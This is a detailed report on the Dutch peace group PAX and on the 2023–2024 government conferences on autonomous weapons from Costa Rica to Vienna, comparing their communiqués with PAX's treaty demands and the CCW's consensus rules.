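# PAX and the Conferences on Autonomous Weapons from Costa Rica to Vienna, 2023–2024

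## PAX, its position, and why states met outside the UN weapons convention

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation that campaigns for an international treaty on autonomous weapons systems. Once a person has activated them, these weapons use sensor data to select and attack targets without further human approval. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs. CCW members decide by consensus, and by the end of 2022 they had not agreed on any binding rules for autonomous weapons. Between February 2023 and April 2024, six governments hosted conferences on these weapons outside the convention, starting in Costa Rica and ending in Vienna.

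PAX came to autonomous weapons through drones. In May 2011, two of its policy officers published *Does Unmanned Make Unacceptable?* (Oudes and Zwijnenburg 2011), which dealt mostly with remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Predator and included a short section on autonomous systems. They doubted that software could judge whether to fire at an anti-aircraft gun on a school roof or an enemy unit sheltering in a busy marketplace, and they concluded that humans must stay in control of warfare. They asked only for a debate, in the Netherlands and abroad, before governments decided whether to buy such machines.

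In 2013 PAX and other non-governmental organisations set up the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, to campaign for a treaty. According to PAX's web page *Killer Robots*, the coalition has grown to more than 200 groups in over 60 countries. PAX has taken part in the Geneva talks since they began in 2014 and sometimes speaks there for the whole coalition. Its employee Roos Boer did so at the September session described in PAX's *Machines should not decide on life and death*.

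The 2011 report carries PAX's earlier name, IKV Pax Christi, which can be confused with Pax Christi International, the worldwide Catholic peace movement. The two are separate organisations, and UN participant lists record Pax Christi International under its own name, so an entry for it is not evidence that PAX attended.

### The weapons and the idea of control

States have no agreed legal definition of an autonomous weapons system, but negotiators usually settle definitions while they draft a treaty. *Why a treaty on autonomous weapons is necessary and feasible* (Kayser, 2023), by PAX's project leader on the subject, starts from the International Committee of the Red Cross's description of a weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The Stop Killer Robots coalition's *SKR Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary General* (2024) highlights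 the most important feature, the period after activation when the weapon can apply force and the person who activated it does not know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where.

One example is the Kargu, a small multi-rotor drone that carries an explosive and can circle over an area before it strikes, which makes it a loitering munition. A user chooses the area and a type of target and launches the drone, which then searches and can attack when its sensor data fit the target type. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used such weapons, programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity" to the operator. Without that link, nobody can approve the strike or call it off. But the quoted phrase describes how the weapons were programmed, which is weaker evidence than a documented attack that no human approved.

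Many loitering munitions still require an operator's approval, so they fall outside the definition. But Kayser points out that the approval step is technically easy to remove. Autonomy in this sense is a function that manufacturers can add to a tank or a ship as readily as to a drone.

PAX's test for whether a weapon is acceptable is meaningful human control, which requires enough human understanding of the weapon, and enough limits on its use, for people to decide on and answer for each use of force. According to Kayser, the user must be able to predict, control and explain an attack's effects on the target and its surroundings. The user does not have to steer the weapon by hand. A user who sends a munition over open sea for twenty minutes to look for warships might pass this test, but one who sends the same munition over a city for six hours to look for trucks probably would not. Because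 the weapon is the same in both cases, a treaty based on this test has to regulate use as well as design.

### What PAX wants a treaty to say

PAX favours a two-tier, or prohibit-and-regulate, treaty, which would ban some autonomous weapons and limit how armed forces may use the others. On its website, PAX says only that fully autonomous weapons, those beyond meaningful human control, are unacceptable. Kayser's fuller version follows a policy that PAX helped to write as a member of the coalition's steering committee, and it contains two bans.

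The first ban covers weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Kayser's example is a system that uses machine learning to change critical parameters of its mission during deployment, so that the user cannot know in advance what it will treat as a target. The second covers any autonomous weapon designed to target people. PAX would forbid a sentry gun that fires at every human shape in a fenced strip, for example, even though such a gun might be predictable enough to pass the test of control.

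For everything else, the treaty would impose positive obligations, meaning things that states must do. Users would have to understand how the weapon works and the setting in which it will attack, and limit its operating time, area and types of target. The weapon would also have to be reliable and predictable.

PAX does not ask for a total ban, and the Goalkeeper, a Dutch gun system that defends ships against incoming projectiles, helps explain why. It works automatically because people are too slow for the job. Oudes and Zwijnenburg accepted in 2011 that this kind of automation protects soldiers, but they also recorded that an error with a weapon of the same general type killed nine people and wounded fourteen during a South African army test in 2007. A ban on all sensor-triggered fire would take away the ship's defence, but with no rule at all, avoiding errors like the South African one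 would be left to chance.

### The reasons it gives

The ethical reason is that nobody should hand a life-and-death decision to a machine. A weapon that looks for people has to reduce them to data points, and no one exercises moral judgement about the particular person it kills. The coalition uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for the broader practice of reducing people to data that is then used to make decisions that harm them. The objection would apply even to a weapon that never misidentified anyone, which explains the separate ban on targeting people.

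The legal argument starts from the fact that the laws of war place duties on people. An attacker must distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military gain, and take precautions. Kayser argues that a user who does not know where, when or against what a weapon will strike can hardly make those judgements, and that it is unclear who is responsible for a violation. A person's legal status can also change quickly, as when a soldier surrenders. PAX goes further on its website, claiming that "experts agree" that use without meaningful human control fails to meet the law. Kayser's claim that the legal judgement becomes "difficult if not impossible" is safer.

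On security, PAX expects that unregulated autonomous weapons will make wars easier to start, set off an arms race, and spread to many kinds of armed actors. It also fears that opposing systems could react to each other and start or escalate a conflict by accident. Kayser supports these forecasts with reasoning and cites no war that autonomous weapons started. He adds that any military advantage from these weapons will be temporary, and that armed forces can get most of the benefit from weapons under meaningful human control. States that are investing heavily in autonomy evidently disagree, and the CCW requires their consent.

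### How a few states can stop the CCW

The rule that gives them this power, Rule 34 on decisions in the CCW Third Review Conference's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006), does not contain the word "consensus" and refers only to Article 8 of the convention. Rosert's *Majorities, Not Consensus* (2021), a policy brief from a peace research institute in Hamburg, explains that Article 8 requires members to adopt new protocols in the same way as the convention itself, which delegates had adopted without a vote in 1980 because they could not agree on how to vote. Later practice reinforced this precedent. The CCW Second Review Conference's *Final Document* (2001) records the president's statement that members had always proceeded by consensus and had taken no decision by vote.

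Consensus requires less than unanimity. Ebo and Prizeman (2026), two officials of the UN disarmament office, define it in *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* as the absence of a formal objection, and a request for a vote counts as an objection. A government may dislike a text, say so for the record, and still let it pass, but a single government can block the text by formally objecting.

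For autonomous weapons, the road to a binding protocol passes through several decisions of this kind:

1. The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body in which states discuss the subject, must agree on its report. Any recommendation in the report needs every participating state to let it through.
2. The CCW's members, at an annual meeting or at a Review Conference, must then agree on a negotiating mandate, an instruction to draft a binding text instead of continuing to discuss one. The convention has 128 members, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), and any of them can object.
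3. If a mandate survived, the finished protocol would need consensus again.

An opponent can usually stop a proposal without openly blocking it, for example by objecting to a word until the majority runs short of time and offers a weaker one. Løvold (2026), a treaty supporter, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that "negotiate" became "elaborate" in this way at the Review Conference of November 2026. Opponents can also use procedural rules. Varella (2024) reports in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* that in November 2024 Russia would confirm the rules of procedure for the CCW's annual meeting only if the others restricted the participation of observers, and the meeting went ahead in informal mode. When only one state objects, others may silently agree with it. Ebo and Prizeman note that in the Conference on Disarmament,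 another consensus body in Geneva, states can "hide behind" the single delegation that speaks up.

Human Rights Watch's *Countering Consensus through Humanitarian Disarmament* (2021) reports that a few countries prevented any progress on autonomous weapons at the Review Conference of December 2021, shortly before the outside conferences. Human Rights Watch, like PAX, campaigns for a treaty, so its complaint about obstruction is no surprise. The UN officials, who take no side on the treaty, also say that consensus made substantive progress difficult, but they add that it kept militarily significant states in the CCW talks.

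Rosert thinks the majority could change the rule. She proposes a two-thirds vote as a fallback when consensus fails, and cites 1995 advice from the UN's lawyers that the 1980 non-decision does not oblige the conference to avoid voting forever. She adds that a majority of members would make up the quorum for such a procedural change. But a quorum sets how many states must be present, not how many must agree. The 2006 draft rules let the conference amend its procedure by "a decision of the Conference", but Rule 34 and the habit of consensus apply to that decision too, so a state that benefits from the habit can object to ending it.

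### What a conference elsewhere can and cannot do

Supporters of weapons treaties have left consensus forums before. When some CCW members opposed bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, willing governments negotiated both treaties elsewhere, in 1997 and 2008. In 2013, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Kayser drew on the mine and cluster munition precedents in an article accepted in January 2023, a month before the Costa Rica conference. He argued that a group of committed states should go first and set a high standard. He expected other states to join later and the norm to influence even those that never joined.

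The membership figures give him some support, since by January 2021 the mine ban treaty had 164 parties and the CCW had 125. However, China, Russia and the United States had joined neither the mine ban treaty nor the cluster munition treaty. Rosert also warns that when supporters meet on their own, opponents no longer hear the arguments that might slowly change their minds.

A government that hosts its own conference is not bound by the CCW's rule, because the event is not a CCW meeting. The host decides whom to invite, what to discuss and what kind of document to produce. If it wants a communiqué, a political text that the participating states adopt, states that dislike the text can stay away or decline to join. If it wants no negotiation, it can issue a chair's summary on its own responsibility. Austria chose a summary for Vienna, as its disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, explained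 at a webinar described in VCDNP's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2024). Kmentt also wanted a broader discussion than the Geneva experts' mandate allowed, with more states and more of civil society. Broader participation matters to a group like PAX because, under the CCW's 2006 draft rules, non-governmental organisations could attend public meetings but needed an invitation to speak in plenary, and working groups normally met in private.

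The same freedom explains why these conferences could not bind any state. A state takes on a treaty obligation by consenting to a treaty, and a communiqué or summary is not a treaty. A host that removes a state's veto over the text still cannot consent on that state's behalf. To create law, the participants would have had to draft a treaty and then join it, as states did with landmines, and even the landmine treaty binds only its members.

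The Austrian diplomat Andreas Bilgeri, writing in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* in 2024, describes the first five conferences as regional and Vienna as their culmination:

- **Costa Rica, February 2023:** regional, for Latin America and the Caribbean, with governments from elsewhere as observers.
- **Luxembourg, April 2023:** regional in Bilgeri's classification.
- **Trinidad and Tobago, September 2023:** regional, for the Caribbean.
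- **Philippines, December 2023:** regional, for the Indo-Pacific.
- **Sierra Leone, April 2024:** regional, for West Africa.
- **Vienna, 29–30 April 2024:** open to states from every region; 144 attended.

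## What the conferences agreed

Governments adopted common texts at three of the five regional conferences, in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, and Sierra Leone. They seem to have adopted none in Luxembourg or the Philippines, and Austria closed the Vienna conference with its own summary. The three common texts and Austria's summary all support a treaty that combines prohibitions with regulations, but they differ on what it should ban and where states should negotiate it.

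### The Belén Communiqué

The Costa Rican government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, convened the first conference on 23 and 24 February 2023. The communiqué is named after the venue, Ribera de Belén, according to The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that Costa Rica's vice minister of multilateral affairs, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, had said at an earlier campaign meeting that his government wanted a legally binding instrument and could not wait any longer.

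Thirteen governments from outside the region sent observers: Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. The list comes from *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, a Just Security article by two Human Rights Watch staff members, one of whom addressed the conference. Only Latin American and Caribbean states adopted the communiqué, so an observer's presence is not evidence that its government agreed with the text. Two of the observers had just promoted weaker texts that included no call for new law. On 16 February the United States proposed a non-binding declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and the Netherlands issued a "call to action" on the same subject, which it said 57 countries had endorsed.

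In the communiqué, the states called meaningful human control "paramount" because they wanted to prevent further dehumanisation of warfare and secure "individual accountability and state responsibility". Individual accountability means that a person, such as a commander, can face trial for an unlawful attack, while state responsibility means that a government answers for what its forces do.

The states also invoked existing law, including the laws of war, human rights law and the UN Charter. They cited the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appeals to the principles of humanity and the public conscience. But unlike governments that consider existing law sufficient, they concluded that the international community had to respond by "developing and strengthening the international legal framework".

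The states' main commitment was to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument "with prohibitions and regulations". They promised to press for negotiations but did not decide to open them, and they neither listed the weapons they wanted to ban nor chose a forum. They recognised a need to work in the CCW and in "other multilateral fora", and some, such as Mexico and Trinidad and Tobago, welcomed the idea of action in the UN General Assembly or the Human Rights Council. The British disarmament group Article 36 conceded in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* that the communiqué contained no roadmap, but valued it for making political work outside the CCW normal and for involving Caribbean states that had no seat there.

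Reports differ on how many states supported the communiqué. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* names 29 Latin American and Caribbean states that took part but credits the text to 33, without explaining the gap. The region has 33 independent states, and the four missing from Scoop's list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. So the higher figure probably counts the whole region, either because delegates spoke in its name or because the absent governments gave their support separately. The Just Security article fits this explanation less well, because it reports that "nearly every country" in the region had endorsed the text and puts the number at "over 30". None of these accounts lists the endorsing states. The figure of 29 participants is therefore firmer, and 33 is best treated as the reported number of endorsements.

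### Luxembourg, Port of Spain, Manila and Freetown

Later documents contain little about the Luxembourg conference of April 2023. Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) states that "most" of the five regional meetings issued communiqués, which implies that at least one did not. When West African governments listed earlier regional texts in April 2024, they cited only those from Costa Rica and Trinidad and Tobago. This indirect evidence suggests that the Luxembourg participants held a discussion but made no joint demand. In the Government of the Netherlands' *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, the Dutch chair of the CCW's expert group still included Luxembourg among the conferences that had been of "immense value" for sharing knowledge and finding common positions.

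The Caribbean conference, held in Port of Spain on 5 and 6 September 2023, adopted the most specific of the conference texts. The crime and security agency of CARICOM, the Caribbean Community, and the office of Trinidad and Tobago's attorney general hosted it, working with Stop Killer Robots and Soka Gakkai International, a Buddhist organisation in the coalition. In the CARICOM Declaration on Autonomous Weapons Systems, member states committed themselves to work towards a treaty that would ban "unpredictable or uncontrollable" weapons that can use force without meaningful human control. The treaty would also ban weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", as Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* quotes the declaration, and regulate all other autonomous weapons.

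Because the Caribbean wording includes "or employed", it also covers a weapon built to attack vehicles that somebody then sets to look for pedestrians. A ban only on weapons designed to target people would leave a loophole for that use.

CARICOM also warned that the weapons could reach gangs and other criminal groups, a regional concern that gets less attention in debates about war. In the declaration, the states asked that a treaty take account of this risk and of policing and border security. They encouraged work in the UN General Assembly "and other inclusive multilateral forums".

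The Philippine foreign ministry organised a meeting in Manila with Nonviolence International Southeast Asia on 13 and 14 December 2023. Officials, lawyers, companies and civil society groups discussed autonomous weapons from an Indo-Pacific point of view. Representatives of Pacific island states, for example, objected to the idea that autonomous submarine warfare is relatively harmless because few civilians are underwater. They pointed out that damage to marine life directly affects their livelihoods.

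The Philippines later sent the UN its own report on the meeting. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), which collects governments' views, mentions that report but no communiqué from Manila. In the same submission, the Philippine government asked for a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations, speaking for itself and not for everyone who attended.

Sierra Leone hosted the last regional conference in Freetown on 17 and 18 April 2024, for the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). It was the first African meeting on autonomous weapons, according to Stop Killer Robots' *ECOWAS states adopt Freetown Communiqué*. In ECOWAS's *Communiqué of the Regional Conference on the Peace and Security Aspects* (2024), representatives of the member states committed to supporting urgent negotiation of a legally binding instrument "with specific prohibitions and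 regulations". They did not specify the prohibitions or name a forum for the negotiations.

The West African states called meaningful human control "critical for upholding ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations". Much of the rest of their text concerns the region's conflicts. The governments warned that the weapons might become easy to copy and trade, and could then reach terrorists and transnational criminal networks. They also used the coalition's term "digital dehumanization", but included no clause on weapons that target people.

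It is not entirely clear how far the West African states had agreed. Sierra Leone presented the communiqué to the UN as "the agreed position" of the ECOWAS states on the need for a binding instrument. Yet in the communiqué those states endorse "working towards the emergence of a common regional position", which suggests they did not yet have a complete one. The two statements are compatible if the governments had agreed that there should be a treaty but still had to settle its contents.

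### The Vienna conference

Austria's conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", directly followed a civil society forum in Vienna. More than 1,000 people attended, including representatives of 144 states, although early press reports gave lower figures. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* calls it the largest gathering on autonomous weapons outside the UN.

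The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, opened the conference by calling this "the 'Oppenheimer moment' of our generation". J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and afterwards argued for international control of nuclear energy. Schallenberg said that technology was "moving ahead with racing speed" and that governments should agree on rules before the weapons spread. The comparison is a bold one, since autonomous weapons did not arrive in a single dramatic event as the bomb did, and some defensive systems of this kind have been in service for decades.

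The keynote speaker was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. Article 36's *Vienna Conference* reports that he stressed the ethical problem of targeting people. Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked for bans on autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, Computer Weekly reported. She also answered the common objection that major powers might refuse to join a treaty, saying that earlier weapons treaties save lives even though some states have never ratified them.

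Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists two high-level panels, one on whether humans are losing control and one on how to move forward. Four expert panels followed:

- **Technology and conflict:** emerging technologies and the future shape of war.
- **Law:** human control and accountability.
- **Ethics:** human dignity and the use of algorithms.
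- **Society:** how the handling of these weapons will affect relations between people and technology.

Officials from three of the earlier host countries, Sierra Leone, the Philippines and Costa Rica, each co-moderated one of these panels. On the law panel, Richard Moyes of Article 36 argued that rules should require people to understand the weapon and the place where they use it. He said states should ban any system that nobody can use with that understanding.

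Participants agreed much less about where to write such rules. Klare (2024) reported in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation* that most appeared to favour leaving the CCW and seeking a treaty elsewhere, preferably through the General Assembly. He counted Austria, Brazil, Egypt, Germany, Mexico, Pakistan and South Africa among them. Australia, Canada, Italy, Japan, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States still considered the CCW the most appropriate forum.

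This division is probably too simple, because a government can want a treaty without wanting to leave the CCW. Pakistan took that position when it wrote to the UN that spring, and its submission described the CCW's expert group as "the most appropriate forum" for developing a legal framework. Klare's "most" also warrants some caution, because Reaching Critical Will lists floor statements by only 56 of the 144 governments.

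#### The chair's summary

Austria issued its summary at the end of the second day, stating that the points were "exclusively the Conference Chair's Summary" and did not prejudice anyone's position. It still reported "strong convergence" on a two-tier treaty, under which states should explicitly prohibit autonomous weapons whose use would always violate international law or that are "ethically unacceptable", and appropriately regulate all others. "Convergence" is weaker than agreement, and "ethically unacceptable" leaves governments free to disagree about which weapons it covers.

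The summary is firmer on human control, which "must prevail in the use of force". It also explains that people cannot control a system they cannot adequately understand or limit to a specific context, so nobody could use such a system lawfully or be held to account for it.

Austria took a more cautious position on targeting people. The summary calls this "a most pressing ethical issue" and adds that weapons built to tell some groups of people from others could inherit biases from their data and algorithms. It does not propose a ban on targeting people as such. Article 36 quoted the phrase as "the most pressing ethical issue", which is stronger. Austria went further in its national submission to the UN in May 2024, where it asked for a ban on weapons that target people in a way that violates human dignity.

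The summary also notes that "many states" had supported a call by the UN Secretary-General and the Red Cross president to conclude negotiations by 2026. But it contains no timetable of its own and does not specify where talks should take place.

Austria invited states to associate themselves with the summary, which they had not negotiated, and then submitted it for the Secretary-General's report on autonomous weapons. Article 36 says states were associating themselves with the summary's "key points". The UN's copy lists 20 states "thus far", as of late May 2024: Albania, Armenia, Austria, Belgium, Chile, Costa Rica, Cyprus, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Georgia, Hungary, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kiribati, Liechtenstein, Madagascar, Malawi, Moldova, Peru, San Marino and Sri Lanka.

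Twenty of the 144 states, about one in seven, are on the list of supporters, including Austria itself. The other 124 did not necessarily reject the text. They had less than a month to respond, and the Philippines and Sierra Leone are not on the list although both had asked for a binding treaty. More states may also have joined later. Still, attendance in Vienna is a poor measure of support for Austria's text.

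### How the texts compare

| | Belén Communiqué | CARICOM Declaration | Freetown Communiqué | Vienna chair's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who adopted it** | Latin American and Caribbean states: 29 took part, 33 reportedly endorsed it | CARICOM member states | Representatives of ECOWAS member states | Not adopted; issued by Austria, with 19 other states associated by late May 2024 |
| **What it would prohibit** | Not specified in the call for a treaty | Unpredictable or uncontrollable weapons that can use force without meaningful human control; weapons designed or used against people | Not specified | Weapons that cannot be used lawfully or are ethically unacceptable |
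| **What it would regulate** | Autonomy in weapons, without details | All other autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons, without details | All other autonomous weapons |
| **Human control** | "Paramount" | Indispensable in the use of force | Critical for ethical, legal and humanitarian obligations | "Must prevail in the use of force" |
| **Targeting people** | No clause in the passages that Just Security quotes | Ban | No clause | An ethical concern; no general ban |
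| **Negotiating forum** | CCW and "other multilateral fora"; no choice between them | Encourages work in the UN General Assembly and other inclusive forums | None named | None named |

Only the CARICOM Declaration contains both of the bans that PAX wants. The broader gatherings produced less specific demands, perhaps because large groups accept general wording more easily, although the Caribbean states also had the advantage of writing after Belén and with campaigners as partners.

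All these documents show positions that governments were willing to declare in public. They have some value because a diplomat who later opposes negotiations will have to explain the change. But the texts are not binding, and governments with quite different preferences can support the same one. Argentina, for example, took part in the Costa Rica conference and in 2024 told the UN that regulation should also include political declarations and codes of conduct. It wanted any measures to leave states free to develop and use autonomous technologies.

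The hosts were still pursuing rules through the CCW in Geneva. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone belonged to a group of 16 states promoting a draft CCW protocol that would ban weapons outside meaningful human control. The regional texts also reached the CCW. In GGE on LAWS's *Chair’s summary* (2024), the chair of the expert group's August session acknowledged the Freetown communiqué as a "joint regional position". Some delegations at that session still maintained that existing law was enough.

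A communiqué also does not record the views of states that did not adopt it. China spoke in Vienna, but on 23 May 2024 it told the UN that the CCW was the appropriate forum and that a "hasty attempt" to start again elsewhere could undo earlier progress. In the same submission, however, China said it was willing to consider a legal instrument banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, as long as states first agreed on what the term covered and kept to the rule of consensus.

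## What PAX did at the conferences and how it judged them

The only known record of PAX's own work at these conferences comes from Vienna, where it helped organise a civil society forum the day before the governments met. Accounts of the five earlier conferences describe the work of the Stop Killer Robots coalition and some of its other members. PAX shares responsibility for the coalition's work because it was one of nine organisations on the steering committee throughout this period, but its seat is not evidence that it sent anyone to San José or Freetown. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2023*, the committee oversees finance, membership and staff and gives guidance on policy and strategy.

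### Costa Rica

The coalition held its own conference in San José from 20 to 22 February 2023, just before the governments met. Human Rights Watch's *Digital Dehumanization Paves Way for Killer Robots* puts attendance at 68 campaigners from 29 countries. It was their first global in-person meeting since the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and its main theme was digital dehumanisation. Campaigners discussed how automated systems can reproduce existing harm and power imbalances in society, and they compared tactics from their own countries.

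Jacqulyn Kantack, a Harvard law student who took part, reports that one session dealt with human rights. The Geneva talks had focused on the laws of war because they take place under a weapons convention. Human rights law also applies to policing, so campaigners could use it to object to autonomous weapons outside armed conflict. Kantack also reports that the coalition had first asked only for a ban on weapons that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and had later added a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. PAX wants both bans.

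Campaigners also considered where states might negotiate. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch presented a report that described the pitfalls of consensus in the CCW and the benefits of two alternatives, the UN General Assembly and a standalone process. The coalition had invited representatives of several states, including Costa Rica's vice minister, to the closing session.

Costa Rica let non-governmental organisations make statements and sit on panels at the government conference. In *Expert Panel on the Social and Humanitarian Impact of Autonomous Weapons*, Docherty (2023) concentrated on weapons that target people and weapons that apply force without meaningful human control. Hayato Yamashita of Soka Gakkai International attended both meetings and spoke at the second, according to the organisation's *SGI Representative Speaks at Conference on Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Neither Kantack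 nor Human Rights Watch mentions PAX, and no other record of a PAX role in Costa Rica is known.

### Luxembourg to Freetown

Luxembourg's defence directorate held a conference on 25 and 26 April 2023 with speakers from governments, the technology industry, research and civil society. Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference 2023* describes five panels, on subjects including military applications, technical challenges and ethics. Some speakers wanted a better understanding of how armed forces should use autonomy, and participants examined the claim that the weapons might "better protect civilians". Enthusiasm for a legal framework varied. Article 36 judged the meeting "less ambitious" than the one in Costa Rica, but saw growing interest in work outside the CCW.

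Stop Killer Robots sent representatives to Luxembourg and Manila. It had a larger part in the Caribbean conference, where it supported the hosts and gave an online presentation through its research team, Automated Decision Research. It also supported the Freetown conference, according to its *Annual Report 2024*. There is no known record of PAX attending any of these four conferences.

### The forum in Vienna

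The forum, "Action at the Crossroads", took place on Sunday 28 April 2024 at the Palais Wertheim. Article 36 reports that Stop Killer Robots, the Austrian Red Cross and PAX organised it "in partnership with the Austrian government". The Austrian Foreign Ministry, however, announced the forum as the coalition's event, "independent of the conference" and with separate registration.

Both descriptions could be accurate, since a government can help with an event without making it part of its own conference. Austria's disarmament director, Alexander Kmentt, spoke at the forum, and the coalition worked with Austria beforehand to encourage states and others to attend the government conference. Article 36 sits on the steering committee with PAX, so it was well placed to know who organised the forum. But the coalition's annual report names Stop Killer Robots as the host and does not mention PAX in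 connection with the forum, so it is unclear how much of the work PAX did.

The forum had 180 registrants, among them academics, officials and journalists, and 38 speakers. One of them was Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for campaigning against landmines. The forum's web page, *Action at the Crossroads*, describes four programme streams that ran at the same time:

- "Activism through Art" was about attracting public interest. Visitors could see an exhibition on digital dehumanisation, try a virtual reality experience and have their picture taken with a "friendly robot campaigner".
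- "Not the Terminator" covered the basics, including how to define autonomous weapons, which existing systems are precursors, and the difficulty of monitoring their development and use.
- "Digital Dehumanisation" dealt with the ethics of letting machines make life-and-death decisions, and with the case for banning machines that can target people.
- "The Human Solution" helped campaigners plan their advocacy for a treaty. Its sessions covered work with parliamentarians and ways to use government conferences and the UN Secretary-General's consultation.

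The programme from Stop Killer Robots (2024) included a panel that applied feminist perspectives to bias and automated killing, and a workshop on how religious leaders and communities could influence negotiations. Another workshop used the meetings in Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, Manila and Sierra Leone as case studies in regional diplomacy. Luxembourg was not included, perhaps because campaigners had found less there to build on.

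These subjects closely match PAX's position, but the programme does not list the speakers at most sessions or the organisation responsible for each one. The evidence that PAX was an organiser is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular argument its staff may have made that day.

There is less evidence that PAX took part in the government conference on the following two days. Stop Killer Robots reports that 60 of its campaigners attended. Reaching Critical Will lists statements by the coalition and by several of its members, including Article 36, Amnesty International and Soka Gakkai International. PAX is not on that list and had no speaker on any panel. Its staff may have attended without speaking, especially since PAX had helped organise an event in the same city the day before.

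The narrative part of PAX's *Annual report 2024* (2026) does not mention Vienna or autonomous weapons, although it lists the military use of AI among technological risks. Its examples of disarmament work are campaigns against cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. Annual reports are selective, so this omission is not evidence against Article 36's account of the forum, but it suggests that PAX did not consider the forum one of its main achievements of 2024.

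### How PAX and the coalition judged the process

PAX's known assessments concern the wider diplomatic process. On its website, PAX argues that most states want new rules to guarantee human control, but that "a small minority of states has obstructed progress" in the CCW because it decides by consensus. It says the subject is therefore getting more attention in other forums, such as the Human Rights Council and the UN General Assembly. PAX credits the General Assembly's 2024 resolution, which set up informal consultations, with creating "additional pressure" for a treaty. It considers a treaty urgent because the technology is developing quickly.

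PAX does not mention the conferences in this account. Its argument for using other forums could easily apply to the Vienna conference, but the pressure it describes comes from the General Assembly.

The coalition's own figures support PAX's claim about the majority. By its count, the number of states in favour of negotiating a binding instrument rose from 90 to 117 in the year to March 2024, when they made up about three-fifths of the UN's 193 members. The other two-fifths are not a small minority, so PAX's phrase is accurate only for the states that actively obstruct the talks. Many others had simply not declared support for a treaty, and campaigners would still have to persuade them.

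At the General Assembly's consultations in May 2025, Stop Killer Robots (2025) called the regional meetings "essential in building momentum" and in bringing in participants from beyond the usual arms control forums. It particularly welcomed the three regional declarations and described Vienna as "a major moment". It said the efforts of all the states involved had helped move the issue beyond Geneva.

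The claim about wider participation is easier to accept than the claim about momentum, since the Caribbean and West African conferences gave governments a chance to discuss their own regional concerns. The coalition's count of supportive states rose during the period of the conferences, but in the same period the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, and the UN Secretary-General and the president of the Red Cross committee jointly appealed for a treaty. The count alone is not enough to separate the effects of these events.

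Immediately after Vienna, the coalition had gone further, arguing that the high attendance "clearly demonstrates the growing consensus" on the need for binding rules. This is a weak argument, because Russia and the United States also attended and spoke. Human Rights Watch (2024) observed more modestly that nearly every speaker had stressed the seriousness of the issue and the need for urgent action, but a government can agree with both points and still oppose a treaty.

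The number of states that associated themselves with Austria's summary is a better measure. The coalition's 2024 annual report gives a figure of 40, twice the number on the UN's list from late May 2024. Support had grown, but 40 is still little more than a quarter of the 144 states that attended. Article 36 was more cautious than the coalition about what Vienna had achieved. It called the conference a "starting point" and urged willing states to begin negotiations.

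### The Belén and Vienna texts beside PAX's demands

PAX is not known to have published a verdict on either the Belén Communiqué or Austria's summary. Readers can still use PAX's demands to compare the two texts, but a gap between a text and those demands is not evidence that PAX complained about it.

The Belén communiqué matches PAX's most basic demand, which is to urgently negotiate a binding instrument. But the states did not define the prohibitions, so a government could endorse the communiqué and later argue for a very narrow ban, for example on weapons that nobody intends to build.

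The Vienna summary is closer to PAX's first ban, on weapons that nobody can use with meaningful human control. Austria's proposed ban on weapons that cannot be used lawfully covers roughly the same systems, because Austria holds that lawful use requires understanding and limits. But PAX would ban a weapon for lack of control alone, whereas under the Vienna wording states could first argue about whether a particular weapon was unlawful.

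PAX's second proposed ban, on weapons designed to target people, appears in neither the Vienna text nor the published quotations from the Belén text. Austria's Vienna text left more room for such a ban, because states could decide that targeting people is "ethically unacceptable" and therefore prohibited. Under that wording, states would still debate the ethics of a sentry gun that fires at people, which PAX would ban outright.

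The conferences also fell short of PAX's position on regulation. The Belén states set out none of the limits on use that PAX wants. Austria recognised the need to limit a weapon to a specific context, which is a step towards PAX's approach, but did not set out the individual obligations.

On content, then, Vienna comes closer to what PAX wants, while Belén has the advantage that governments adopted it together.

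### What was still missing in September 2025

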